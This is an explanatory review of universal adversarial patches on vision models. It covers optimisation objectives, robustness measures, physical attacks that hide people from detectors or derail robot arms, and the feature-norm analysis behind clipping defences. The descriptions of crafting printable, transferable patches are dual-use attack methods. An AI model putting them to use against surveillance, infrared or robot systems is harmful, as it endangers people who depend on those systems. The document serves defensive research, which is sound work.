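# Universal adversarial patches on vision models, and defences that limit feature norms or token attention

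## Image classifiers, universal patches and how robustness is measured

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. A universal adversarial patch is a small image region, optimised once, that makes a classifier answer wrongly on many different pictures and in many positions. In *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, Yu, Chen and colleagues tested such a patch on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. The network classified 76.1% of the pictures correctly without a patch, but only 0.3% with a patch that covered 5% of each picture and was optimised to produce the answer "toaster". A classifier that always answered "toaster" would score about 0.1%, since roughly one test picture in a thousand shows a toaster.

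Researchers have tried defences that act inside the model. In convolutional networks, these limit the size of the internal vectors that a patch produces, and in vision transformers, the other main design, they limit how much attention a patch can draw. Both are hard to follow without some background on how the models work.

### How a convolutional network reaches an answer

A convolutional network passes a picture through many layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters, often three positions high and three wide, across its input, and each filter produces one number at every position it visits. The numbers from one filter form a channel. The layer's channels are stacked to form its feature map, a grid in which each position holds a list of channel values called a feature vector.

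He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, designed ResNet-50 for images of 224 by 224 pixels. The network shrinks the grid to 112 positions a side, then 56, 28, 14 and finally 7, while the number of channels grows from 64 to 2,048. The last feature map therefore has 49 positions, each with a feature vector of 2,048 numbers.

The network then averages those 49 vectors into a single one. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed this step, global average pooling, in place of the bulky trained layers that earlier networks had at this point. Averaging has no parameters to train, and it makes the result less sensitive to where in the picture an object happens to be. A final layer turns the averaged vector into one score per class, called a logit:

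$$F_y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i \cdot w_y + b_y$$

Here $F_y$ is the logit for class $y$, $n$ is the number of positions (49 in ResNet-50), $f_i$ is the feature vector at position $i$, $w_y$ is a list of 2,048 trained weights for class $y$, and $b_y$ is a trained constant. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. To get probabilities, it applies the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

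Each position thus adds its own term to every logit, and the same factor of 1/49 stands in front of all of them.

### Tokens and attention in a vision transformer

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, adapted the transformer, a design from machine translation, to classify images without convolution. Their model cuts the picture into squares, commonly 16 by 16 pixels. The transformer literature calls these squares "patches", but this report calls them "tiles" to avoid confusion with adversarial patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 rows of 14 tiles, or 196. A trained linear map converts the pixel values of each tile into a vector, the token, and the model adds a second trained vector that encodes the tile's position. The model also puts a class token in front, which corresponds to no part of the picture and gathers information from the other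 tokens, bringing the total to 197.

The tokens then go through a stack of layers, twelve in the "Base" version. In each layer the model computes three shorter vectors from every token by means of trained matrices. The query of one token is compared with the key of another, and the closer the match, the more of the second token's value flows into the first. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the formula:

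$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables of the queries, keys and values, with one row per token. $K^{\top}$ is $K$ with rows and columns swapped, so $QK^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every query with every key. $d_k$ is the length of a query or key vector. The softmax works along each row and turns the scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Multiplying by $V$ then gives each token a weighted average of all the values.

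Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the typical size of the scores from growing with $d_k$, the dimension of the query and key vectors. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish, which hampers training. In the Base vision transformer, $d_k$ is 64, so the model divides by 8.

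Small differences in score produce large differences in attention weight. When all 197 scores in a row are equal, every token receives about 0.5% of the attention. If one score is 8 higher than the rest after the division, its token receives about 94% and the other 196 share the remaining 6%.

The Base model runs twelve such operations in parallel in each layer, called heads, each with its own trained matrices, and combines their outputs. It adds the result to the old token and passes each token separately through a small network before the next layer begins. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the class token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried averaging the tile tokens, as ResNet averages its feature vectors, and this worked about equally well once they had adjusted the learning rate. The two designs differ mostly in how information travels. A convolutional filter covers only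 its neighbourhood, so ResNet needs many layers to combine information from distant parts of the picture, whereas attention connects every tile with every other, and with the class token, from the first layer on.

Research on patches still uses the original set-up. *MRCert* (2026), for example, tests defences on a vision transformer with pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, against patches 16 and 32 pixels wide. The smaller patch has the area of one tile, about 0.5% of the picture.

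### What kind of attack

Much of the earlier research on fooling classifiers studied faint perturbations, in which the attacker changes pixels across the whole picture, each by too little for a person to notice. With a patch, the attacker can change only a small area but may set its pixels to any value. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin found that this freedom makes attacks much more successful. They attacked a single tile of each picture. With unrestricted pixel values, they fooled ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on 39.4% of the pictures and the vision transformer DeiT-tiny on 63.3%. When the change inside the tile had to be imperceptible, the figures fell to 2.9% and 11.2%.

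Those patches were image-specific: Gu and colleagues optimised each one for one picture and one position, and it hardly ever worked on another picture. A universal patch must work on pictures its maker has never seen. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made the first ones in *Adversarial Patch* by optimising a single pattern over many pictures and placements, and found that it needs far more area than an image-specific attack. Gu and colleagues left universal patches out of their study because they rarely succeed within a single tile. A result for an image-specific patch is therefore weak evidence of what a universal patch of the same size can do, and the two should not be ranked together.

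A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong answer, such as "toaster". An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong answer counts as success. Gu and colleagues' untargeted attacks succeeded 30.6% of the time against ResNet-50 and 61.5% against DeiT-small, a transformer of similar size. Their targeted attacks succeeded 7.4% and 24.9% of the time, respectively. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) notes that researchers usually test targeted attacks when proposing an attack and untargeted attacks when proposing a defence, since each is the harder case to succeed in. Yu and colleagues propose a defence but tested it with targeted patches, so their results don't show how well it would work against untargeted ones.

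Most measurements, including the drop from 76.1% to 0.3%, are digital, meaning the tester pastes the patch into the image file. In a physical attack, the patch has to work despite changes from printing, lighting, viewing angle and the camera. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists dozens of physical attacks, including ones that use stickers, clothing and projected light.

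Attackers also differ in what they know. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box if the attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most send queries and read the answers, and grey-box if the attacker's knowledge falls in between. A white-box attacker can use the model's gradients to work out how to change each pixel of the patch to raise the wrong class's score. Few real attackers know that much, but researchers use white-box tests to find the worst case.

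A white-box attacker should know a model's defence as well as the model itself. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified. The attacker uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model, the agreed statement of what an attacker may know and change. If the defenders then change their method, the attacker starts again on the new version.

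However, testing a defence with an adaptive attack is only weak evidence that it is robust. Tramèr and colleagues got around all thirteen published defences they examined, although the designers had already tested almost all of them adaptively. Those defences dealt with perturbations other than universal patches, but they failed for a reason that applies to patch defences too. Each defence needed to be tested with an attack fitted to its own weak points, and the designers had often reused an attack that had worked against something else.

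Testers who run several attacks should also count a picture as a failure if any of the attacks fools the model on it, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 40 pictures out of 100, with no overlap. The model withstands each attack on 60 pictures, but it withstands both on only 20, so an attacker who can choose the attack for each picture succeeds on 80.

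### Four measures

Clean accuracy is the share of all test pictures that a model classifies correctly when they are unaltered. Robust accuracy, which Yu and colleagues call adversarial accuracy, is the share of all test pictures that it classifies correctly with the patch in place. The fooling rate is the share of the pictures classified correctly without the patch that the model misclassifies with it, so a low value is good.

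An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of changing the base. Two models classify the same 1,000 pictures, and for simplicity the patch never turns a wrong answer into a right one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the patch | 800 | 600 |
| Still correct with the patch | 400 | 400 |
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| Fooling rate | 50% | 33% |

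Models A and B have the same robust accuracy. B looks clearly better when judged by fooling rate, but only because it had fewer correct answers to lose. Subtracting the fooling rate from 100% gives the share of a model's correct answers that survive the attack, and multiplying that share by the clean accuracy gives the robust accuracy. For A, this is 50% of 80%, or 40%. By the same arithmetic, ResNet-50's fall in accuracy from 76.1% to 0.3% implies a fooling rate of at least 99.6%.

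Even this conversion fails for the figures of Gu and colleagues, who count only pictures that both models under comparison classify correctly. If models A and B both classified 550 pictures correctly, and A alone classified another 250 correctly, A's fooling rate would exclude those 250. This is a fair way to compare two models, but the result cannot be compared with a robust accuracy from another paper.

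*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) calls a picture certified when the model is proven to give the correct answer for every patch the threat model allows, whatever its pixels or position. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that are certified for a stated patch size. No attack within the threat model can reduce accuracy below this figure. Robust accuracy measured against a particular attack is an upper bound, since a more effective patch might do more damage. Accuracy under the worst possible patch lies between the two.

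The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under a real attack can be very large. *PatchCleanser* (2021) is a defence that covers parts of the picture with masks and compares the model's resulting answers. On ImageNette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, it reached a certified accuracy of 97.5% against patches covering 1% of the picture. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied the same defence to an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 that reads traffic signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the picture. Certified accuracy was 4.8%, while accuracy under a real patch was 74.6%. After training on masked pictures, the two figures rose to 60.0% and 85.7%. The real patch was not adaptive, because it targeted the model without its defence, so 74.6% and 85.7% probably overstate the system's robustness. A better attack could lower them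 by an unknown amount, but the proof guarantees that they would not fall below 4.8% and 60.0% respectively.

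## How a universal patch is made and where it has worked

An attacker makes a universal patch with the same procedure that trains neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights until it gives the right answer on many pictures. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the patch's pixels until the network gives wrong answers across them.

### The optimisation problem

Pasting the patch into a picture is the simple part. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Adversarial Patch and Camouflage Attacks on Aerial Object Detection*, write it as

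$$\tilde{x} = (1-M_t)\odot x + M_t\odot T_t(p)$$

Here $x$ is the picture and $p$ is the patch. $T_t$ moves, turns, resizes or recolours the patch, and $t$ is one particular combination of these changes. The mask $M_t$ is 1 at every pixel the patch covers and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The patch therefore completely replaces the picture inside the mask and leaves the rest unchanged.

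Brown and colleagues then looked for the patch that makes a chosen class as probable as possible on average:

$$\hat{p}=\arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y}\mid\tilde{x})\big]$$

The target class is $\hat{y}$, for example "toaster", and $\Pr$ is the probability that the network assigns to this class for the pasted picture $\tilde{x}$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training pictures $x$ and the combinations $t$, which include the patch's location. $\hat{p}$ is the patch with the highest average.

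There are far too many combinations to compute this average exactly, so the attacker works with small random samples. One round of the loop goes like this:

1. Draw a few pictures at random, and for each one a location, an angle and a size.
2. Paste the current patch into each picture accordingly.
3. Run the pictures through the network and average the logarithm of the probability of "toaster".
4. Compute the gradient, that is, how much this average would rise or fall with a small change in each pixel of the patch.
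5. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the average, and start again with new pictures.

Because of the logarithm, the attacker gains most from improving the patch on pictures where it still fails. Raising the probability of "toaster" from 1% to 10% adds 2.3 to a picture's term, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds only about 0.1.

### Why averaging makes a patch portable

A patch made without the averaging depends heavily on its surroundings. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, optimised patches for one picture and one position. When they moved a patch by a single pixel, the network returned to its original answer with high confidence. The patch also failed on other pictures, unless they copied a wide border of the original picture with it.

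Averaging gradients over many pictures and positions removes the patch's dependence on a particular background. The gradient from any one picture combines changes that help only against that background with changes that raise the target's score almost anywhere. When gradients are averaged, the background-specific changes point in different directions and largely cancel, while the more general changes add up.

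In *Suppress with a Patch*, Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022) measured how much a patch's training position matters. They attacked YOLOv3, an object detector, which draws a box around each object it finds and names its class. Their success rate is the average share of objects that the detector finds next to a plain white patch but misses next to the adversarial one. A patch trained only in the centre of the picture had a success rate of 95% there, but about 18% when shifted by one pixel. Training at random positions gave 72.1%, a lower rate than the centred patch reached in its own spot, but the patch could then be used anywhere in the picture. Choosing a separate position for every picture in a batch gave 73.5%, but repeated runs with the same settings differed by up to 3.75 points, so the gain may be chance.

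*Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) notes that faint perturbations spread across a whole picture lose their effect under new camera angles, rotations and lighting. To make a patch that withstands such changes, attackers use expectation over transformation. They turn, resize and brighten the patch at random during training and average over the results, which keeps only patterns that work under all of these changes. The method covers only the range of changes used in training, and Brown and colleagues advise readers who print their sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

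Printing causes further losses, because a printer cannot reproduce every colour and a camera blurs fine detail. Attacks on detectors therefore often add two penalties, which Shrestha and colleagues give in this form:

$$p^{\star}=\arg\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[L_{\mathrm{det}}(f(\tilde{x}))\big]+\lambda_{\mathrm{nps}}L_{\mathrm{nps}}(p)+\lambda_{\mathrm{tv}}L_{\mathrm{tv}}(p)$$

$L_{\mathrm{det}}$ is the detection score from the detector $f$ that the attacker wants to lower. $L_{\mathrm{nps}}$ penalises colours that a printer cannot produce, and $L_{\mathrm{tv}}$ penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The two constants $\lambda$ weight these penalties.

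Pavlitskaya and colleagues printed patches trained only with changes of position, and no objects disappeared. When they added random changes of hue, brightness, saturation, contrast and size, and rotations of up to 15 degrees, objects did disappear, with an average success rate of 56.1%. The paper doesn't give the number of printed trials, so it is unclear how much of that figure comes from a camera and how much from simulated distortions.

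### The toaster patch and LaVAN

Brown and colleagues tested their patches on five ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet-50 and an older convolutional network, VGG16. In one test they optimised a patch on all five networks and tried it on the same five. In the black-box test they optimised it on four and tried it on the fifth. They pasted each size of patch at random places in 400 pictures. Larger patches succeeded more often, and the patches did far better than a photograph of a real toaster pasted in the same way. According to Karmon and colleagues, a patch made for known networks had to cover about 10% of the picture to succeed about 90% of the time. A version disguised as a tie-dye peace sign needed about 35%.

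Brown and colleagues printed the patch as a sticker on an ordinary colour printer. VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence, and as "toaster" with 99% confidence once the sticker was on the table. VGG16 was one of the five networks used to make the sticker, so this was a test on a known model. The sticker sometimes worked on a third-party image recognition app whose model they had not used, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. These tests show that a printed universal patch can work, but not how often, because Brown and colleagues gave no success rate for either one.

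*ImageNet-Patch* (2022) uses the same method for standardised testing. It is a dataset built with patches optimised on several models at once, under rotations and similar transformations. Researchers can use it to test how well these patches transfer to a new model.

*LaVAN* changed the objective. Instead of raising the probability of the target class, Karmon and colleagues raised its logit and at the same time lowered the logit of the network's original answer:

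$$\hat{p}=\arg\max_{p}\ \big[F_{\mathrm{target}}(\tilde{x})-F_{\mathrm{source}}(\tilde{x})\big]$$

Karmon and colleagues found that optimisation was faster when they worked with logits, which, unlike probabilities, can change independently of one another. Their patches took up about 2% of the image (42 by 42 pixels in a 299 by 299 picture) and did not cover the main object.

Karmon and colleagues made both image-specific and universal patches. They made each image-specific patch for one picture, one target class and one fixed place near a corner. For the universal patches, they drew a random picture from a set of 100, and a random position, at each optimisation step. They made one universal patch for each of 14 target classes and tested them in the bottom right corner of 100 new pictures.

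| Outcome on the network Inception v3 | Image-specific, unrestricted values | Universal, unrestricted values | Universal, valid pixel values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class with at least 90% confidence | 79% | 43% | 28.3% |
| Target class ranked first | 91% | 89% | 74.1% |
| Original answer gone | 98% | 100% | 78.9% |

"Unrestricted" means that the patch could contain pixel values brighter or darker than an image file can store. Only the last column describes patches an attacker could put into a picture. Even there, a patch covering 2% of the area produced the chosen wrong answer about three times in four, though the rate depended heavily on the class chosen. "Baseball" usually worked more than nine times in ten, while "volcano" mostly stayed below four in ten. Karmon and colleagues suspect that a class recognisable by local texture is easier to imitate in a small square than one defined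 by overall shape.

The 2% patch area in *LaVAN* is not directly comparable with Brown and colleagues' 10%. Karmon and colleagues attacked one known network with an upright patch of constant size, while Brown and colleagues required theirs to work when rotated and rescaled and, in the ensemble version, to fool five networks. *LaVAN* also reports no physical test and no test on an unknown model.

The two groups disagreed about why patches work. Brown and colleagues proposed that a patch is much more salient to the network than any real object. Karmon and colleagues used the gradient to move misclassified pictures back towards the right answer, and in some pictures most of the required changes lay outside the patch. I would not put much weight on this as evidence against the salience explanation, since the pixels that most easily correct the answer need not be the ones that caused the error.

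### Making objects vanish

Brown and colleagues expected an object detector to report the toaster patch as a toaster and to find everything else in the scene as before. *DPatch* (2018) confirmed that the original patch does not disturb a detector such as Faster R-CNN. A classifier gives one answer per picture, but Faster R-CNN examines about 20,000 regions, and a patch made for a classifier cannot influence them all. To influence all the regions, *DPatch* optimised a patch against the detector itself. The resulting square of 40 by 40 pixels stopped detectors from locating real objects, or made them report only the patch. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) reports that the attack cut the mean average precision of the detector YOLO, a standard score that combines missed objects and false alarms, from 65.70% to 0.02%.

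In a vanishing attack, the goal is that the detector reports nothing at all. Many detectors compute an objectness score for each candidate box, which expresses how likely the box is to contain any object, and discard boxes with low scores. Pavlitskaya and colleagues attacked that score directly:

$$\hat{p}=\arg\min_{p}\ \sum_{l=1}^{3}\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d}\mathrm{ReLU}(O_{l,d})$$

Here $O_{l,d}$ is the objectness of candidate $d$ in output layer $l$, of which YOLOv3 has three, and $D$ is the number of candidates. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the attacker does not try to lower scores that are already low. The formula contains no class names or correct boxes, so the patch can be trained on any collection of unlabelled photographs. In a small trial on eight pictures, patches below 60 by 60 pixels removed less than half of the objects, while patches of 100 by 100 pixels, or 5.78%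 of the picture, removed more than 90% under ideal conditions.

These patches can be placed anywhere in the scene, while others go on the object they are meant to hide. The surveillance survey describes a printed sheet by Thys and colleagues that hides the person holding it from YOLO. The training loop in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) runs a detector on a batch of photographs, pastes a randomly transformed patch on every person it finds, and adjusts the patch to lower the objectness scores. To make the patch work on unknown detectors, the attacker trains it to lower the scores of several detectors at once.

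In *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2019) pasted the same patch on every face, usually on the forehead, where it covered about a quarter of the face's box. They optimised the patch only to lower the scores of boxes around real faces. It still came to look like a face, whether they started from random noise or an image of a lemon or a parachute, and the detector identified it as one.

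On the easiest part of the test set, the detector found 73.4% of faces without a patch and 2.7% with the universal patch. A patch of plain noise lowered the figure to 54.9%, so covering the forehead explains less than half of the loss. Photographs of real faces in the same place lowered it to between 30% and 40%, so looking like a face doesn't explain the full loss either.

A patch meant to hide a face is of little use if the detector draws a box around the patch instead, so Yang and colleagues also lowered the scores of boxes on the patch. This removed the false faces but weakened the attack, and the detector now found 20.6% of real faces. With patches made on two other detectors, SSD and RetinaNet, the attacked detector still found about 29% of faces. With a patch made on Faster R-CNN it found only 3.8%, but Yang and colleagues had built the attacked detector into their version of Faster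 R-CNN, so it was not really unknown to them. All their tests were digital.

There is less physical evidence for cameras that look down from drones. Shrestha and colleagues reviewed 107 papers and found that researchers mostly treat a change of viewpoint as a change in the object's size. That is reasonable when the camera is directly overhead, but a slanted view also distorts the patch and hides some surfaces. Most collections of real aerial photographs don't record the camera's height and angle, so the effect of viewpoint is hard to measure.

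### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers target models that earlier researchers had not attacked. *Vision Transformers* (Cools, Maathuis and colleagues, 2025) attacks transformers that decide whether a picture shows a person. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) hides pedestrians from infrared cameras. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attacks vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. In the table, a model is "known" if the attackers used it to make the patch, even if they saw only its output scores.

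| Attack | Digital, known model | Digital, unknown model | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cools and colleagues: people missed | 40.04% to 99.97% | One example picture | Not tested |
| Hu and colleagues: pedestrians missed | 20.20% to 89.91% | 14.30% to 63.29%, with a patch made on YOLOv3 | 92.59%, known model |
| Lu and colleagues: robot tasks completed | 76.5% without patch, 0.5% with it | 98.25% and 5.75% on a related model; 92% and 86% on an unrelated one | All trials failed, unknown model |

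Cools and colleagues wanted patches that would work on clothing. Besides rotation, shear, noise and changes in size and lighting, they added a simulated crease to the patch at every training step. They optimised a separate patch for each of four transformers, so they carried over the method from convolutional networks, not a finished patch. At test time the patches covered 30% to 60% of the picture, and the results were compared with those for uncovered pictures, so the models may have missed some people simply because the patch hid them.

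Of the two Google models, the one trained on the larger collection, ImageNet-21k, missed 40.04% of people, and the other missed 66.40%. Cools and colleagues conclude that more varied training data makes a model more robust. That may be right, but the conclusion is based on one pair of models, and the patch for the ImageNet-21k model had about a quarter fewer training steps.

An infrared camera records heat, so colours and fine textures are useless to an attacker. Hu and colleagues instead used cold packs worn on the body, which show up as dark areas with smooth edges. Their design is a six-by-six grid of blocks with curved sides, and the attacker chooses which blocks to fill and how far each side bulges. They searched without gradients, adjusting 50 candidate designs over ten rounds and moving each towards its own best result so far and the best of the group. They judged each design by the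 detector's confidence, averaged over all pictures and simulated distortions.

A design made on YOLOv3 transferred well to other convolutional detectors, scoring 60.20% on Faster R-CNN, but poorly to the transformer DETR, where it scored 14.30%. The transfer figures need some care because, oddly, a design made on DETR scored 90% on Mask R-CNN, more than the 85.05% scored by the design made for Mask R-CNN itself.

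For the physical test, Hu and colleagues took 232 infrared pictures of people at distances from 4.8 to 8.4 metres. YOLOv3 missed everyone up to 6 metres, and 85.29% at 8.4 metres. Overall it missed 92.59%, well above the 62.42% in the digital test, probably because the people stood close to the camera. Hu and colleagues report no physical trial with cold packs in an arbitrary layout. In the digital test, the best of a set of randomly drawn designs reached 55.41%, so much of the effect seems to come from the cold areas themselves, and less from their exact shape.

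Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *RECLAIM* that a robot's wrong movement changes what its camera sees, and the error can grow from step to step. They report that an earlier attack by Wang and colleagues caused up to 100% of tasks to fail in simulation and succeeded in over 43% of real-world trials.

Lu and colleagues aimed at robots whose model the attacker does not have. They optimised their patch on a public model, OpenVLA-7B, and ignored its final movements. Instead they tried to change its internal features as much as possible, in size and in direction, because different models may share features even when they move differently. They support this with an inequality:

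$$\lVert\Delta g\rVert_2\ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\lVert\Delta z\rVert_2-\varepsilon$$

$\Delta z$ is the change that the patch causes in the features of the available model, and $\Delta g$ is the change in those of the unknown model. The matrix $A$ approximately converts the first model's features into the second's, $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and $\varepsilon$ limits the error of the conversion. If $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is close to zero, the inequality guarantees nothing. Lu and colleagues show that a linear conversion explains about 65% of the variation in the second model's features and that the strongest shared directions agree almost perfectly, but neither result shows how large $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is. Their experiments are stronger evidence. In one setting, the robot completed 61.5% of tasks under the full attack and 85.75% without the feature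 terms. Leaving out a term that draws attention to the patch changed the result by only one point.

The patch covered 5% of the camera image. The fall from 98.25% to 5.75% happened on OpenVLA-oft-w, a further-trained version of OpenVLA. The unrelated model $\pi_0$ still completed 86% of tasks, six points fewer than without a patch. A patch of random noise lowered OpenVLA's success rate by about five points. On this evidence, the patch transfers strongly between models in the same family but barely to unrelated ones.

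Lu and colleagues call some further results "physical" because they trained those patches on recordings of real robots, but they tested them in the same simulator, where the related model still completed 40.25% of tasks. They ran only three tasks on an actual robot, three times each, with the patch in different places, and the robot failed every time. If the nine runs were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true failure rate as low as about 72%.

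## Why a small patch can decide a convolutional network's answer

ResNet-50 averages 49 feature vectors, arranged in a 7 by 7 grid, before it classifies a picture. A universal patch covering 5% of the picture has the area of only about two and a half grid positions, but Yu and colleagues explain in their 2021 paper on clipping that the feature vectors around such a patch are unusually long. A few long vectors can outweigh many short ones in the average. For example, if 48 positions each contribute 1 to the logit for "banana" and one position contributes 60 to the logit for "toaster", the averages are 0.98 and 1.22, so the network classifies the picture as a toaster.

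The feature norm is the length of a feature vector, the square root of the sum of its squared channel values. It is a way to measure the salience that Brown and colleagues proposed as the reason patches work.

Averaging across positions often dilutes the evidence for a small real object so much that the network gives a different answer. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, applied the final layer of ResNet-50 to each position separately to get logits for each one. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, the correct class had the highest logit in at least one position in 38.9% of images, but it was the network's overall answer in only 7.2%.

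### How far a patch's influence reaches

The number of feature vectors a patch can change depends on their receptive fields. The theoretical receptive field of a feature vector is the region of pixels that can affect it at all. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) reports that this region is 483 pixels wide in ResNet-50, more than twice the width of the picture. A patch could therefore, in principle, change all 49 vectors.

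But most of that region has very little influence. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured each pixel's influence by the derivative $\partial y_{0,0}/\partial x_{i,j}$, which is how much the output at the centre changes when pixel $(i,j)$ changes slightly. The effective receptive field is the region where this derivative is not negligible.

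Pixels near the centre have more influence because more paths lead from them to the output. Take a single row of pixels and two layers with filters three pixels wide. Five pixels can affect the central output, and the numbers of paths from them are 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. With three layers there are seven pixels, with 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths. As layers are added, this pattern approaches a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve of the normal distribution. For $L$ layers of filters with equal weights and width $k$, its standard deviation is

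$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{L(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

With filters three pixels wide, 20 layers give a theoretical receptive field 41 pixels wide and a standard deviation of 3.7 pixels. With 80 layers, the theoretical field is 161 pixels wide, but the standard deviation only doubles, to 7.3 pixels.

Luo and colleagues derived this for networks without nonlinear steps, and extended it to ReLU by assuming that whether a unit is switched off doesn't depend on the weights. Training breaks such assumptions and also widens the effective field. In a ResNet they trained to label street scenes, the effective field grew from about 100 pixels in diameter before training to about 150 afterwards, still less than a third of the theoretical field's width of 505 pixels.

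Yu and colleagues carry this result over from single pixels to a patch. Let $x$ be the clean picture, $\tilde{x}$ the patched one, and $f_{i,k}$ the value of channel $k$ at position $i$ of the last feature map. Then

$$f_{i,k}(\tilde{x})-f_{i,k}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[\nabla f_{i,k}(x+\gamma(\tilde{x}-x))\big]\cdot(\tilde{x}-x)$$

$\gamma$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so the expectation is the average gradient along the path from the clean image to the patched one. This step is exact. The difference $\tilde{x}-x$ is zero outside the patch, so only the patch's pixels contribute.

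Yu and colleagues then approximate the average gradient by the effective receptive field, centred on position $i$, so the change in the feature vector falls off with distance from the patch roughly as a Gaussian does. This approximation is open to doubt, because the effective receptive field describes ordinary pictures, while an attacker picks pixel values that provoke an unusual reaction from the network. But if the real gradients are larger by the same factor everywhere, the factor cancels later, and only the shape of the fall-off matters. Yu and colleagues measured that shape on ResNet-50 and found a Gaussian-like decline from the centre of the patch.

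ResNet-50's effective receptive field has an estimated radius of 71 pixels. Neighbouring positions in the last feature map are 32 pixels apart, so the patch mainly affects feature vectors within about two positions of it.

### The condition for a successful attack

Write $f_i$ for the clean feature vector at position $i$ and $d_i$ for the change that the patch causes there, so that the patched vector is $f_i+d_i$. Let $c$ be the class that the network chose for the clean picture and $t$ the attacker's target. The attack needs $F_t(\tilde{x})>F_c(\tilde{x})$. In the logit formula for average pooling, with $n$ positions, class weights $w$ and constants $b$, this means

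$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\big(f_i\cdot w_t+d_i\cdot w_t-f_i\cdot w_c-d_i\cdot w_c\big)+b_t-b_c>0$$

Yu and colleagues drop two parts of this. They ignore the constants $b_t$ and $b_c$ as small, and they ignore $f_i\cdot w_t$ because a clean picture of, say, a dog contains almost no evidence for "toaster". The condition becomes

$$\sum_i\big(d_i\cdot w_t-d_i\cdot w_c\big)>\sum_i f_i\cdot w_c$$

The left side is the patch's total effect in raising the target class and lowering the original class. The right side is the clean image's evidence for its original class, summed over all 49 positions.

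A dot product is the product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors. If the target's weight vector is no longer than the original class's, the weight lengths can be taken out, and a successful attack requires

$$\sum_i\lVert d_i\rVert\big[\cos(d_i,w_t)-\cos(d_i,w_c)\big]>\sum_i\lVert f_i\rVert\cos(f_i,w_c)$$

To get a condition on lengths alone, Yu and colleagues set the cosines to ideal values. They let every clean vector point exactly along $w_c$, which makes the cosine on the right 1. For the left side they assume that $w_t$ and $w_c$ are at right angles. The bracket is then largest when $d_i$ points along $w_t-w_c$ (for weight vectors of equal length), halfway between "towards the target" and "away from the original class". The two cosines are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$, and their difference is $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.414. This leaves

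$$\sqrt{2}\,\sum_i\lVert d_i\rVert>\sum_i\lVert f_i\rVert$$

In total, then, the changes must be at least 71% as long as all the clean feature vectors together.

### A lower bound on the ratio

Yu and colleagues define the incremental feature norm ratio as the largest change the patch causes at any position, divided by the average clean norm:

$$R=\frac{\max_i\lVert d_i\rVert}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\lVert f_i\rVert}$$

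How large $R$ has to be depends on how widely the change is spread. Let $m$ be the sum of all the changes divided by the largest one. If the patch changes one position and no other, $m$ is 1. If it changes all 49 equally, $m$ is 49. Substituting this into the previous condition gives

$$R>\frac{n}{\sqrt{2}\,m}$$

Yu and colleagues write the same bound in terms of the effective receptive field, from which they calculate the spread.

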